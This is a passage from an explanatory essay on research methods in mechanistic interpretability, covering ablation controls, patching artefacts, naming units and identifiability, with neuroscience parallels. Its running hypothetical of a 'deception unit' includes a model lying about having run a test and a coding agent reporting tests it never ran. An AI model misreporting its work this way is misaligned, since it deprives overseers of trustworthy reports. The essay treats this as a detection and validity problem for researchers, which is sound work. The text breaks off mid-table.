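The most obvious reason a part that matters can seem unnecessary is that another part can do the same job. Researchers can often expose this redundancy by removing the alternatives together. For example, two areas of a monkey's brain can each trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter* reports that permanently destroying either one causes only a passing deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. Hu and colleagues describe a similar result in mice that had to remember which movement to make. When experimenters briefly silenced the planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced it in both halves, its activity did not recover before it was time to move.

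In a network, such an experiment takes one extra run per prompt, and the researcher can choose any combination of parts. Nobody can try every combination, so researchers remove a suspected part, look for parts that have become more active, and remove those too. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads this way. The drawback is that removing enough parts will break any behaviour.

A random control guards against this. Suppose ablating a circuit of 26 heads lowers a model's score on some task by 60 per cent. This means little if ablating random sets of 26 heads lowers it by 55 per cent. The random sets should have as many heads in each layer as the circuit, because heads near the output tend to affect it more directly. Ideally, their heads should also write to the residual stream about as strongly. The researcher should ablate them in the same way as the circuit. Ranking the circuit's drop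 in score among those of, say, 100 such sets gives a p-value, as with null networks.

Shi and colleagues ran this kind of control for the four circuits from trained transformers. Ablating each circuit did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size from outside it. When the random sets came from the whole model, ablating the docstring circuit no longer clearly did more damage, perhaps because the model is so small that a random set often includes parts of the circuit. The indirect-object circuit passed both versions of the control, even though it had failed all three strict tests. Passing this control is a minimum requirement that a seriously incomplete explanation can meet.

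### A matrix of circuits and tasks

Random controls do not show whether a circuit serves one task or many. To test this, Mechanistic Validity recommends ablating each circuit in turn and measuring performance on every task. Ten circuits and ten tasks require 100 measurements, which take an afternoon on a small model, whereas a neuropsychologist would have to wait for ten patients with the right injuries.

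The figures in this example are invented. They give the percentage of normal performance that a model loses.

| Ablated | Indirect objects | Later years | Repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object circuit | 80 | 5 | 45 |
| Greater-than circuit | 5 | 70 | 5 |
| Induction circuit | 40 | 5 | 90 |
| Random heads | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first two circuits show a double dissociation, so neither circuit is a general bottleneck and neither task is simply more fragile than the other. A bottleneck would appear as a row of high numbers, while a column of high numbers would suggest that the task uses parts throughout the network.

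The indirect-object and induction circuits overlap, but this need not count against either, because a part can contribute to several tasks. Wang and colleagues found induction heads, which normally help a model to continue repeated text, inside the indirect-object circuit, where they help to locate the repeated name. The site suggests summarising each row with an index of specificity, such as the loss on the circuit's own task divided by the average loss on the others. For the indirect-object circuit this is 80/25, or 3.2. Without the repeated-text column it would be 80/5, or 16. Researchers could raise the index by leaving out tasks that share parts with the circuit, so they should choose the tasks before they see the results.

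A matrix with large numbers only on the diagonal can still mislead if the tasks differ in many ways, as the games on Jonas and Kording's microprocessor did. Tasks that differ in only one respect are more informative. For example, one task could use ordinary indirect-object prompts, and another could use the same sentences with a third name in place of the repeated one. If ablating a head hurts the model's choice of a name in the first task but not in the second, the head probably has something to do with the repetition.

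## Interventions that put a network into states it never reaches

When researchers ablate an attention head, they may set its output to a value that never occurs in training or ordinary use. The later layers' response to that value may show how the network handles damage rather than how it normally works. Patching carries the same risk, even when the copied activation comes from a real run.

### Three ways to ablate one unit

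In the toy network that scores film reviews, ablating unit B to zero was safe because B is 0 on most reviews. Many units in real networks aren't usually 0. Suppose a unit U has an activation of 4 on every question and 8 on every statement, and questions and statements are equally common. Two later units take U as input: D computes U − 6 and E computes 2 − U, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The network's output is D + 3E.

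On a statement, D is 2 and the output is 2. On a question, both units pass on 0. E is inactive on every real input because U never falls below 2.

| What replaces U's activation | Value | Output on questions | Output on statements | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 or 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The mean | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its activation on a random input | 4 or 8 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | 1 |

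Zero ablation shows what the network would do without the unit. On real inputs, the output is higher when U is higher. But setting U to zero raises the average output from 1 to 6, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that U holds the output down. The whole rise comes from E, which plays no part in the network's normal operation.

Mean ablation holds U at its average activation, 6, and removes only the information about which input the network received. The output is now the same for questions and statements, which correctly shows that the network relied on U to tell them apart. But the average output also falls from 1 to 0. This drop is an artefact, because U never takes the value 6 in normal operation and the output at 6 differs from the average of the outputs at 4 and 8.

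Resample ablation, which is activation patching from a randomly chosen input, tests how much the output depends on the activation coming from the right input. The average output stays at 1, so a researcher who compares only averages will find no effect. Comparing each run's output with its original output shows a change of 2 in half of the runs.

Zero ablation is the relevant test for someone who wants to delete units to make a network smaller. For finding out what information a unit carries, it is better to replace the unit's activation with a mean or a resampled value. Wang and colleagues used a mean for the indirect-object circuit.

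Resampling can still produce an unnatural state. Suppose a second unit always has the same activation as U. Copying only U from a statement into a question gives activations of 8 and 4, a combination that never occurs naturally, although each value is common. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this problem is general. If the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius 1, taking one coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the other from (0, 1) can give (1, 1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from the centre. With enough swaps, the same thing happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the units' axes.

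### Corrupting a prompt with noise or with another name

Researchers who use activation patching also have to choose how to corrupt the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two common methods. One adds large random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, and the other replaces those tokens with similar ones, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum".

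The methods led to different conclusions about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. With noise, the effect of restoring layers of ordinary units peaked clearly around layer 16. That peak was two to five times as high as the one with replacement, which was hardly noticeable. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Nanda looked for 13 heads from the main groups in the published circuit. When they measured effects by the probability of the right name, each method found six of the heads, and at most four were found by both.

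The researchers suspected that noise was disrupting the mechanism as well as removing information. On normal prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. When the researchers replaced the repeated name with the other one, the pattern was the same with the names' roles swapped. With noise, the heads divided their attention almost evenly, 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that steer this attention brought back the model's full preference for the right name after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

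The results also depend on how the effect of patching is measured. In the prompts with a replaced name, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so patching in a head that works against that answer could lower the probability by no more than 0.03. Measuring probability missed one such head for this reason, but measuring the difference between the two names' logits revealed it. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing tokens and measuring logit differences.

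They describe the evidence about noise as tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave sharper peaks than noise did. Even with natural prompts, the results depend on which names are corrupted. Corrupting the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the name movers, while corrupting its first mention and the other name found all three with almost every technique. The two experiments trace different information through the model, so a researcher has to say which information the corrupted prompt removes.

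### Stimulating a brain into unfamiliar patterns

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they drive neurons with electricity or light. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, treat each pattern of neural activity as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The patterns that occur during a task fill only a small part of this space, which they call the intrinsic manifold. An artificial stimulus can easily push activity off it. They compare this to a Martian who studies a clock by moving single atoms but would learn more by turning a cogwheel.

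In one experiment, researchers stimulated the human retina with spots of light about as wide as a single cone, a colour-sensitive cell. People reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. The result is valuable now that scientists understand colour vision, but Jazayeri and Afraz think that researchers who had started with such experiments might have missed the basic fact that colour vision depends on three types of cone.

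They are especially wary of negative results. If stimulating a group of cells has no effect on behaviour, the cells may be irrelevant, or the stimulation may not have reproduced their normal firing pattern. This ambiguity also weakens some double dissociations. Suppose activating cell type X changes one behaviour but not another, while activating type Y does the reverse. X could still contribute to the second behaviour in a way that the stimulation didn't imitate.

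Crude stimulation works better where neighbouring neurons have similar functions. In area MT of a monkey's brain, neurons that prefer the same direction of motion sit close together, so a current that excites all of them produces activity close to a natural pattern. Experimenters used this kind of stimulation to show that MT contributes to the perception of motion.

Neuroscientists can seldom check how close a disturbed brain state is to the states the brain normally reaches. Jazayeri and Afraz write that researchers can rarely characterise the disturbed state fully, and the stimulated cells may also drive others that nobody is recording. A network researcher can record a layer and every later one on 100,000 ordinary inputs, then record the same layers after an intervention and compare the two sets of recordings.

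The comparison still requires judgement, because a layer with 3,072 units has far more possible combinations of activations than any sample can cover. Whether a state counts as natural also depends on the inputs, since a state that never occurs on indirect-object prompts may be common on computer code.

### A patch that switches on a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch a direction in activation space instead of a whole component. They move one activation along the direction until its position matches that of another activation, leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the network never uses.

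Their toy network copies its input to its output. Given an input x, its three hidden units have activations x, 0 and x. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, and unit 1 has no effect on it. The table shows the results of patching activations from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| Patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
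| The diagonal between units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected, because nothing reads it. Unit 2 is connected but dormant, because it is 0 on every input. Patching either one alone changes nothing. Along the diagonal direction, which combines the two, the run on 5 lies further only because of unit 1, but the patch closes that gap by raising both units by 2. This switches on unit 2, which brings the output to 5. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the diagonal carries the input.

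Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that carries the order of the two names in the indirect-object task, and patched it to make the model choose the wrong name. They searched the ordinary units in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream just after them. The figures give the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's logit difference in favour of the right name. If a figure is above 100, the model favours the wrong name on average.

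| What they patched | Ordinary units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| All activations at that location | −8 | 123.6 |

The three results are similar in the residual stream, but in the ordinary units most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly helps the model choose correctly. Such directions are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 units but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they could still find such a direction, and its effect was stronger.

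They also patched directions in GPT-2 XL that made it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. In a range of layers, these patches were nearly equivalent to a popular method of editing facts by changing weights. This may explain why, as mentioned earlier, an edit can succeed in a layer that does not seem to store the fact.

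### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as facts about the geometry of a network. Activations naturally vary in directions that later parts ignore, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part too. Their example is unit 3 in the toy network, which both sides accept as the unit that carries the input. When they remove the disconnected part of its direction, the patch raises the output to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject unit 3 as well.

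The figure of 1.8 arises because removing part of a direction shortens it, whereas the definition of a patch requires a direction of length 1. With the length restored, the output is 5 again, but the suspicious diagonal also gives 5. The output depends on only one combination of the three units, so removing the disconnected part turns both directions into the same one. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network, though their calculation doesn't show why. The test is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where up to 768 combinations matter.

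Their other objections concern the experiments. The patch in the ordinary units changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they consider a null result. They also point out that a logit difference can fall by half while the probability of the right name moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Those probabilities apply to a model that is almost undecided, whereas GPT-2 Small normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1. A 46.7 per cent fall in the logit difference would reduce those odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect even though it rarely changes the answer.

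The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may have found a direction that only produces the other answer. In the experiment on names, they tested on new names and sentence templates.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found the order of the names in the residual stream and hardly any trace of it in the ordinary units. Patching those units shows what the model would do if they were in that state, but not that they pass on the order of the names in normal use. The result with random weights is the best evidence against that claim. If an untrained layer contains such a direction, finding one in a trained layer is weak evidence of what training put there.

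### When a departure does harm

To see how common unnatural states are, Grant and colleagues tested three methods: adding the average difference between two classes of input, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. They measured the gap between natural and altered activations with the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. All three methods produced a larger gap than comparing natural activations with themselves did.

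Putting a network into a state it never reaches doesn't always matter. Moving an activation in a direction that all later layers ignore can't affect the output. If later layers use only the sign of a value, changing it from 3 to 7 is also harmless, even in a context where 7 never occurs. Whether the change is harmful depends on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't affect the output can still mislead a researcher who is studying a layer between the intervention and the output.

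To show a harmful case, Grant and colleagues built a small network that distinguishes class A from class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation made the network answer A, as intended. But in one of the two cases they worked through, the only unit producing that answer was inactive on every natural input from either class. In an extended version of the network, the unit also made a context signal of 0.8 enough to trigger a third answer, C, which normally requires a signal above 1. Testing the intervention only without that signal would not have revealed this problem.

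Grant and colleagues then added a penalty to distributed alignment search that keeps altered activations close to natural ones with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance between them without reducing accuracy. On artificial data, directions with larger distances in training did worse on classes the search had not seen, and distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in their accuracy. Distance is therefore a useful warning sign, but the penalty does not distinguish harmless departures from harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues concede that a small distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

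### What to report

Anyone who publishes an ablation or a patch should therefore state where the substituted values came from (the replacement distribution). For example, a paper could write "We replaced the head's activation with its activation on a random prompt from the same template" instead of "We ablated the head", so that readers can judge what the experiment tested. Running a second kind of ablation takes little time, and if the two results disagree, as they do for unit U, at least one of them needs explaining.

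Researchers should also measure how far the altered activations lie from natural ones, and compare that distance with the distance between two separate natural samples. They should measure whole patterns of activation as well as single units, because two values that are each ordinary may never occur together. They can also list the later units that become active only after the intervention. If a unit is inactive on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, it is probably active on fewer than 3 in 10,000 inputs of that kind. When such a unit accounts for most of an effect, the experiment has probably found a dormant pathway.

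Finally, the researcher should look for natural inputs that put the component into the same state. In the name-order example, they can swap the names in the sentence and check whether later heads respond as they did to the patch. Natural inputs change many activations at once, so they can't isolate one component as a patch can. Because the two tests have different weaknesses, agreement between them is much better evidence than either result alone.

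### When an unnatural state is fair evidence

Some claims are about states that a network reaches only under intervention. If a company steers its chatbot by adding a vector to the activations during every conversation, it needs to know how the altered network behaves, because that is the network its users deal with. An engineer who deletes units to save memory likewise needs to know how the smaller network behaves. Makelov and colleagues make a similar allowance for editing facts, which is supposed to change the model. However, a successful edit doesn't show that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer.

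Researchers may also need to push activations outside their natural range to test whether a network ignores something. To show that later layers don't use a direction, they have to shift activations along it and find that nothing downstream changes. A large shift is a stricter test than a small one.

An unnatural intervention can reveal a normal mechanism if its effect is specific enough. Michael Long and Michale Fee cooled HVC, the song area discussed earlier, to slow its activity. The birds sang more slowly, but the song kept its overall form. Jazayeri and Afraz point out that the activity had unnatural timing but a natural pattern at each moment. General damage would be unlikely to slow the song while preserving its form, so the result is good evidence that HVC controls the song's speed.

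## From a measured effect to a named function

Cooling HVC slowed the song, but the claim that HVC controls the song's speed goes further, because it gives the area a function. Network researchers go beyond their measurements in the same way whenever they name a part. Suppose they find a unit in a language model that is active on 95 per cent of a set of deceptive replies and 2 per cent of honest ones, and call it a deception unit. The name is an interpretation of those measurements, and anyone who hears it will expect the unit to respond to lies on any subject and to stay inactive when the model makes an honest mistake.

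A measurement has construct validity if it captures the property it is supposed to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for psychological tests, since nobody can directly observe a trait such as anxiety. Full access to a network does not solve this problem. A researcher can record the unit's activity on a billion replies, but someone still has to decide which replies are deceptive because the weights don't contain those labels.

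If every deceptive reply in the set came from a prompt that told the model to play a liar, three names could fit the unit equally well but lead to different predictions about other replies.

| Reply | "Deception" | "False statement" | "Playing a role" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lies about having run a test | Active | Active | Inactive |
| The model gets a date wrong by mistake | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
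| The model misleads a user with a true statement | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| The model plays an honest pirate | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

Collecting such replies and recording the unit might take an hour. This is a great advantage over brain research, but it helps only if the researcher has thought of the other functions the unit might have.

### Four claims of increasing strength

People often treat several different claims between a measurement and a full explanation as one. The toy network that scores film reviews is small enough to illustrate all of them.

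| Claim | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | B's activation shows whether a review with "good" also contains "not" | A probe on B is always right |
| The network uses it | The score depends on B | Ablating B moves "not good" from −2 to 0 |
| The part has a particular role | B detects "good" and "not" together | B stays at 0 on "not" alone |
| The parts form a mechanism | "Not" turns A off and, with "good", turns B on | Patching B into "good" gives 0, and patching A and B gives −2 |

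Someone who stopped after the second row could still make the earlier mistake of calling B a detector of "not". Hu and colleagues organize their principles of inference around the same gaps. They advise researchers to get from use to role by stating the operation a part performs and deriving predictions from it, including where an effect should appear and which later quantities should not change. To get from roles to a mechanism, researchers have to disturb particular inputs and paths and check how the parts depend on one another.

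### Information the network does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) gave the classic demonstration that a network can carry information that doesn't help it do its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one network, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 training pairs. Since the tense never varied, it could not help the network choose an answer. They trained a second network on an equal number of ordinary pairs, then probed both networks for tense using new sentences. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for the object.

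The figures are the probes' accuracy, in per cent, for one of the designs they tested. Guessing would give 50.

| Property | Ordinary training | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the words that revealed the answer in the test sentences did not appear in the probes' training data. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which other researchers had trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues initialised an ordinary network with random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. In an artificial task, networks even encoded a property that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

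The experiment used recurrent networks and simple sums of word embeddings, which transformers have since replaced. It is harder to repeat with today's language models because they learn to predict all kinds of text, and almost every property of language is of some use for that. Researchers can't easily set up the training so that a model doesn't need a given property. The result also shows only that the network could do its task without tense, and the network might still have used tense.

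Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how its word predictions changed. They found that a probe's high accuracy at detecting a property did not mean that the model used that property for its predictions. The method has the same difficulties as any ablation, and erasing part of speech may also erase correlated information, such as word endings.

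The same gap exists in brains. Hu and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which researchers could decode a picture's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. More recent work on networks further weakens the inference from probes by showing that random networks pass many of the same tests.

### Selective units that hardly matter

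A unit's selectivity is another tempting basis for a name. In the deletion experiments of 2018, Morcos, Barrett and their co-workers measured it as

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class of image and m₂ its average on all the others. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all of them scores 0.

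Nothing in this formula refers to what later layers do with the unit. Suppose a network adds up two units to get its score for "dog":

| Unit | Average on dogs | Average on other images | Selectivity | Weight | Adds to the gap between dogs and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Q | 6 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.0 |

P looks like a dog detector, but Q does more than twice as much to separate dogs from other images. A neuroscientist with an electrode would notice P first and would have no easy way to read the weights. A network researcher can read them, though in a deep network a unit's effect also depends on all the layers between it and the output.

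The weak relation between selectivity and importance is an old result for this field, but Hu and colleagues cite work from 2026 by Dipani and Ratan Murty that supports it. They also cite experiments by David Bau and co-workers in which changing units with a clear meaning did change a network's behaviour, so a selective unit is a reasonable place to start looking. But in the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode what an animal's task required after leaving out the individually selective neurons. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis, and to check whether a larger or smaller unit of analysis explains the behaviour better.

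### Names that change with the examples

Researchers usually name a unit by reading the inputs that activate it most, and the name depends on where those inputs come from. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues examined neurons in BERT using several collections of text. A neuron could seem to stand for one simple idea in one collection and a different one in another, partly because each collection covers only a narrow range of English. For example, a neuron that responds to lists of short items would look like an ingredients neuron in a cookbook and a team-selection neuron in the sports pages.

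Circuits have the same weakness. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that existing methods find circuits that depend strongly on the dataset chosen to represent a concept and often fail on other kinds of data. It proposes running the search on many random subsamples of the dataset. This should catch a circuit that depends on a few odd examples, but it can't test the circuit on kinds of text the dataset lacks, such as writing about sport when the dataset is a cookbook. For that, the researcher needs a second source of text, preferably one where a rival name for the circuit's function predicts a different result.

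A picture made to activate a unit can also mislead. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) retell an example of a neuron that responds to random visual noise, like television static. The image that activates it most may be a plain grey square. Each pixel is most likely to be near the middle of its range, so the most probable image is middle grey throughout, but noise with thousands of pixels almost never looks like that. Someone who saw only the optimal image would name the neuron after an input it almost never receives.

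### Reverse inference

Brain imagers call reasoning backwards from brain activity to a mental process "reverse inference", and Russell Poldrack's 2006 criticism of it became a standard reference. For example, a study might find that a region associated with fear is active while people watch a political advert, and conclude that the advert frightened them. That conclusion does not follow, because things other than fear may also activate the region.

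Bayes' rule gives the probability that the researchers want:

P(fear | active) = P(active | fear) × P(fear) / P(active)

Here P(active) covers every way in which the region can become active:

P(active) = P(active | fear) × P(fear) + P(active | no fear) × P(no fear)

In an invented example, the region is active in 80 per cent of experiments that involve fear and 40 per cent of those that don't, and one experiment in ten involves fear. Then P(active) is 0.08 + 0.36 = 0.44, and the probability of fear given activity is 0.08/0.44, or about 18 per cent. Activity raises the probability of fear from 10 per cent, so it is evidence of fear, but fear is still unlikely.

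The same calculation applies to the deception unit, which was active on 95 per cent of deceptive replies and 2 per cent of honest ones.

| Share of replies that are deceptive | Probability that a reply is deceptive if the unit is active |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% |

The first row describes a typical test set, half deceptive and half honest. The last row, with 1,000 deceptive replies in a million, may be closer to ordinary use. The unit would be active on 950 of those deceptive replies and on 19,980 honest ones.

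With full access, a network researcher can measure one quantity in the formula, how often the unit is active in general, by running the model on a million ordinary replies and counting. Neuroscientists can estimate the same quantity for a brain region only from the experiments that other people happened to run. The other quantities still require somebody to label replies as deceptive or honest. Reading a sample of the 19,980 false alarms would help more than calculating the result more precisely. The unit may be a noisy detector of deception if the false alarms have nothing in common, but it is probably misnamed if nearly all of them are fiction.

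### What a name needs

Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science* distinguishes what researchers observe from what they call it. Anyone can compute how strongly head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit attends to each name in a sentence. But "name mover" is a theoretical term, and according to the site, it needs a rule stating what measurements must show for a head to qualify. Without such a rule, two researchers who disagreed about whether a head in another model is a name mover would have no way to settle it.

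A rule alone would be too easy to meet, because a researcher could define a name mover as whatever the search returned. Cronbach and Meehl required a construct to sit in a network of relations with other constructs and observations. The site's example of a name that meets this requirement is the induction head. Induction heads attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. They work with heads in earlier layers that record which token came before. If the name is right, a model with such heads should also continue repeated sequences, and the heads should appear during training at about the time of a sudden change in the training loss. Each of these four predictions could fail without the others, so together they are much better evidence than four measurements of attention.

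The name "the layers that store facts" is less secure. Mechanistic Validity's *Knowledge Neurons / ROME* suggests that the layers researchers identified as storing facts might instead process information about whatever the sentence mentions, and lists this as an alternative that nobody has formally tested. Under either name, disturbing the layers should damage the model's recall of facts. The predictions differ for a task that needs the subject of the sentence but no stored fact about it, such as choosing between "he" and "she".

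Psychologists also check whether different methods' results for the same construct agree more closely than one method's results for different constructs. Suppose two methods find circuits for indirect objects that overlap with a Jaccard index of 0.5. If the first method's circuits for indirect objects and for later years overlap with an index of 0.6, much of its output probably reflects which heads it tends to select regardless of the task. The two tasks could also really share heads, so the comparison works best with several tasks and at least one method that works from the weights without running the network.

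### The case for neuroscience's lessons

Leavitt and Morcos think the main problem is a shortage of falsifiable hypotheses. They accept the use of intuition but argue that researchers too often stop there, and that attractive pictures make this worse by making people feel they understand, whether or not the pictures are accurate. Their main example is saliency maps. In one study, seeing these maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images, and in a later study on new images, the maps improved predictions only weakly.

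They ask researchers to state what result would support a hypothesis and what result would count against it. The claim "This unit has something to do with deception" rules out almost nothing. The claim "On 500 replies in French, the unit will be active on at least 80 per cent of lies and at most 5 per cent of honest mistakes" could fail in two ways. Mechanistic Validity also requires a measure, a threshold and a dataset in advance, and without them no claim can rise above its lowest grade.

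Full access makes this standard easier to meet, but also easier to evade. A neuroscientist who registers a prediction before a year of animal experiments can't have seen the result, but a network researcher may have run the whole experiment the night before registering. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud therefore requires researchers to register a prediction before they generate the test data, and then to test it blind on models they set aside.

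In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies find a component with a causal effect and treat its location as the explanation. They recommend explaining a network at the three levels that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed for the brain in 1976. The first level describes what the system computes and why, the second describes the algorithm it uses, and the third describes the parts that carry out the algorithm. For the film-review network, these would be the verdict on a review, the rule that "not" reverses "good", and units A and B.

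Vilas and colleagues argue that each level helps with the others. Scientists had long known which brain circuits are involved in speech, but they understood what the parts did much better after proposing the steps that speech processing requires. Vilas and colleagues suspect that a similar list of steps for recalling a fact might have prevented the mistaken expectations about editing facts in language models. The suggestion is plausible but untested, and researchers who begin with a tidy algorithm may think they have found it in a network that actually works by many overlapping rules of thumb. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also favour strategies from the life sciences, because they think explaining a system piece by piece does not show how it works as a whole.

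### The five-part framework

Mechanistic Validity is the most detailed attempt to turn these lessons into a standard. It is a website last updated in 2026, not a reviewed paper, and its main pages list no author. It divides the evidence for a claim into five types, described in *The Five Validity Types*.

| Type of validity | Question about the deception unit | Field it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is "deception" clear enough to test? | Philosophy of science |
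| Measurement | Would the method give a similar score without a real signal? | Measurement theory |
| Internal | Does the unit matter for deception in particular? | Neuroscience |
| External | Does the result hold on other prompts and models? | Pharmacology |
| Interpretive | Does the conclusion go beyond the evidence? | Interpretability |

The framework gives a separate verdict on each type instead of a single score, so strong evidence of one kind cannot hide the absence of another. A claim made without addressing these questions is what the site calls "a measurement with a story attached". The framework improves on *Understanding AI from the Inside*, whose five criteria are faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. None of these directly tests whether a name is correct, and a false description may still be easy to understand. *Understanding AI from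 the Inside* acknowledges that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis, a concern that also applies to the website's thresholds.

Neuroscience's checklist of necessity, sufficiency, specificity, consistency and control of confounds needs changes before it applies to network circuits, although the site claims it applies "without modification". The same page describes a difference between lesions and ablations, and although it gets the biology wrong, a difference of that kind would require a modification. Consistency also needs a new definition when every rerun gives the same numbers. The site also says that the checklist covers only one of five types of validity, so a circuit could pass every item and still have the wrong name.

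The verdicts also need more work. According to one page, no published paper has reached the top grade, "Validated", but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* lists a small network that performs modular addition under "Validated (within scope)". Two pages also rank the grades "Triangulated" and "Mechanistically supported" in opposite orders. The questions are useful for checking a claim, but two reviewers could not yet apply the grades and expect to agree.

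### Does the name have to be right?

Some people would rather judge an explanation by what they can do with it. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, an online essay, compares the task to debugging a large program. Nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash, but engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely, or that a patch removes a flaw without causing new ones. The essay argues that explanations of language models should be similarly local, reproducing the model's behaviour exactly within a stated range of inputs and letting people predict what an intervention will do there. Different explanations could be acceptable for different purposes.

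On this view, a company that uses the deception unit as an alarm should ask how many lies it catches and how many honest replies it flags. If the unit catches 95 per cent of lies in customer-service chats with a tolerable number of false alarms, the company can use it there without settling whether it represents deception, falsehood or role-play. This approach sensibly avoids arguments that would change no decision. The test is also demanding, because many explanations with persuasive names would fail to predict the effect of an intervention.

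The difficulty begins when the company uses the alarm in a new setting, such as an agent that writes software and lies by reporting tests it never ran. A unit that responds to deception should still work, but one that responds to role-play will miss these lies. The success rate measured in chats doesn't show which kind of unit the company has. The company can collect new examples and measure again, but it must first know that the new setting is different enough to need a test, and it may have few confirmed lies to test on.

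Someone who takes the practical view therefore doesn't need a correct name for the tool, provided they state exactly where it has passed its tests and claim nothing more. "Active on 95 per cent of lies in these chats" is a modest and useful description. Calling the same unit a deception detector encourages people to trust it on replies that nobody has tested.

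## When several explanations pass every test

Researchers who claim to have found the mechanism behind a behaviour usually test one explanation and accept it if it passes, but a quite different explanation might have passed the same tests. This is less of a problem for a description such as "active on 95 per cent of lies in these chats", which has few competing alternatives because it is so narrow.

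A question is identifiable if the possible evidence singles out one answer. Suppose someone wants to know the weight of each of two parcels but can only put both on the scale together. If one weighing is typically off by 50 grams, the average of a thousand will typically be off by less than 2. They will then know the total precisely, but not how it divides, because parcels of 3 kilos and 1 kilo give the same reading as two of 2 kilos. Larger samples reduce only the error in the total, and confidence intervals describe only that error. To learn what each parcel weighs, they would need to be able to weigh one parcel alone.

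*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines identifiability for networks similarly. Researchers choose the questions an explanation must answer, the explanations they will allow, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the smallest error, apart from differences the researchers agreed in advance to ignore.

### Two pathways to one output

The paper's example is a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Units A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. To score a circuit, a researcher sets every unit outside it to zero and compares the resulting output with the full network's output, which always equals X.

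| Circuit | Output when X is 0 | Output when X is 1 | Perfectly faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 0 | 0 | No |
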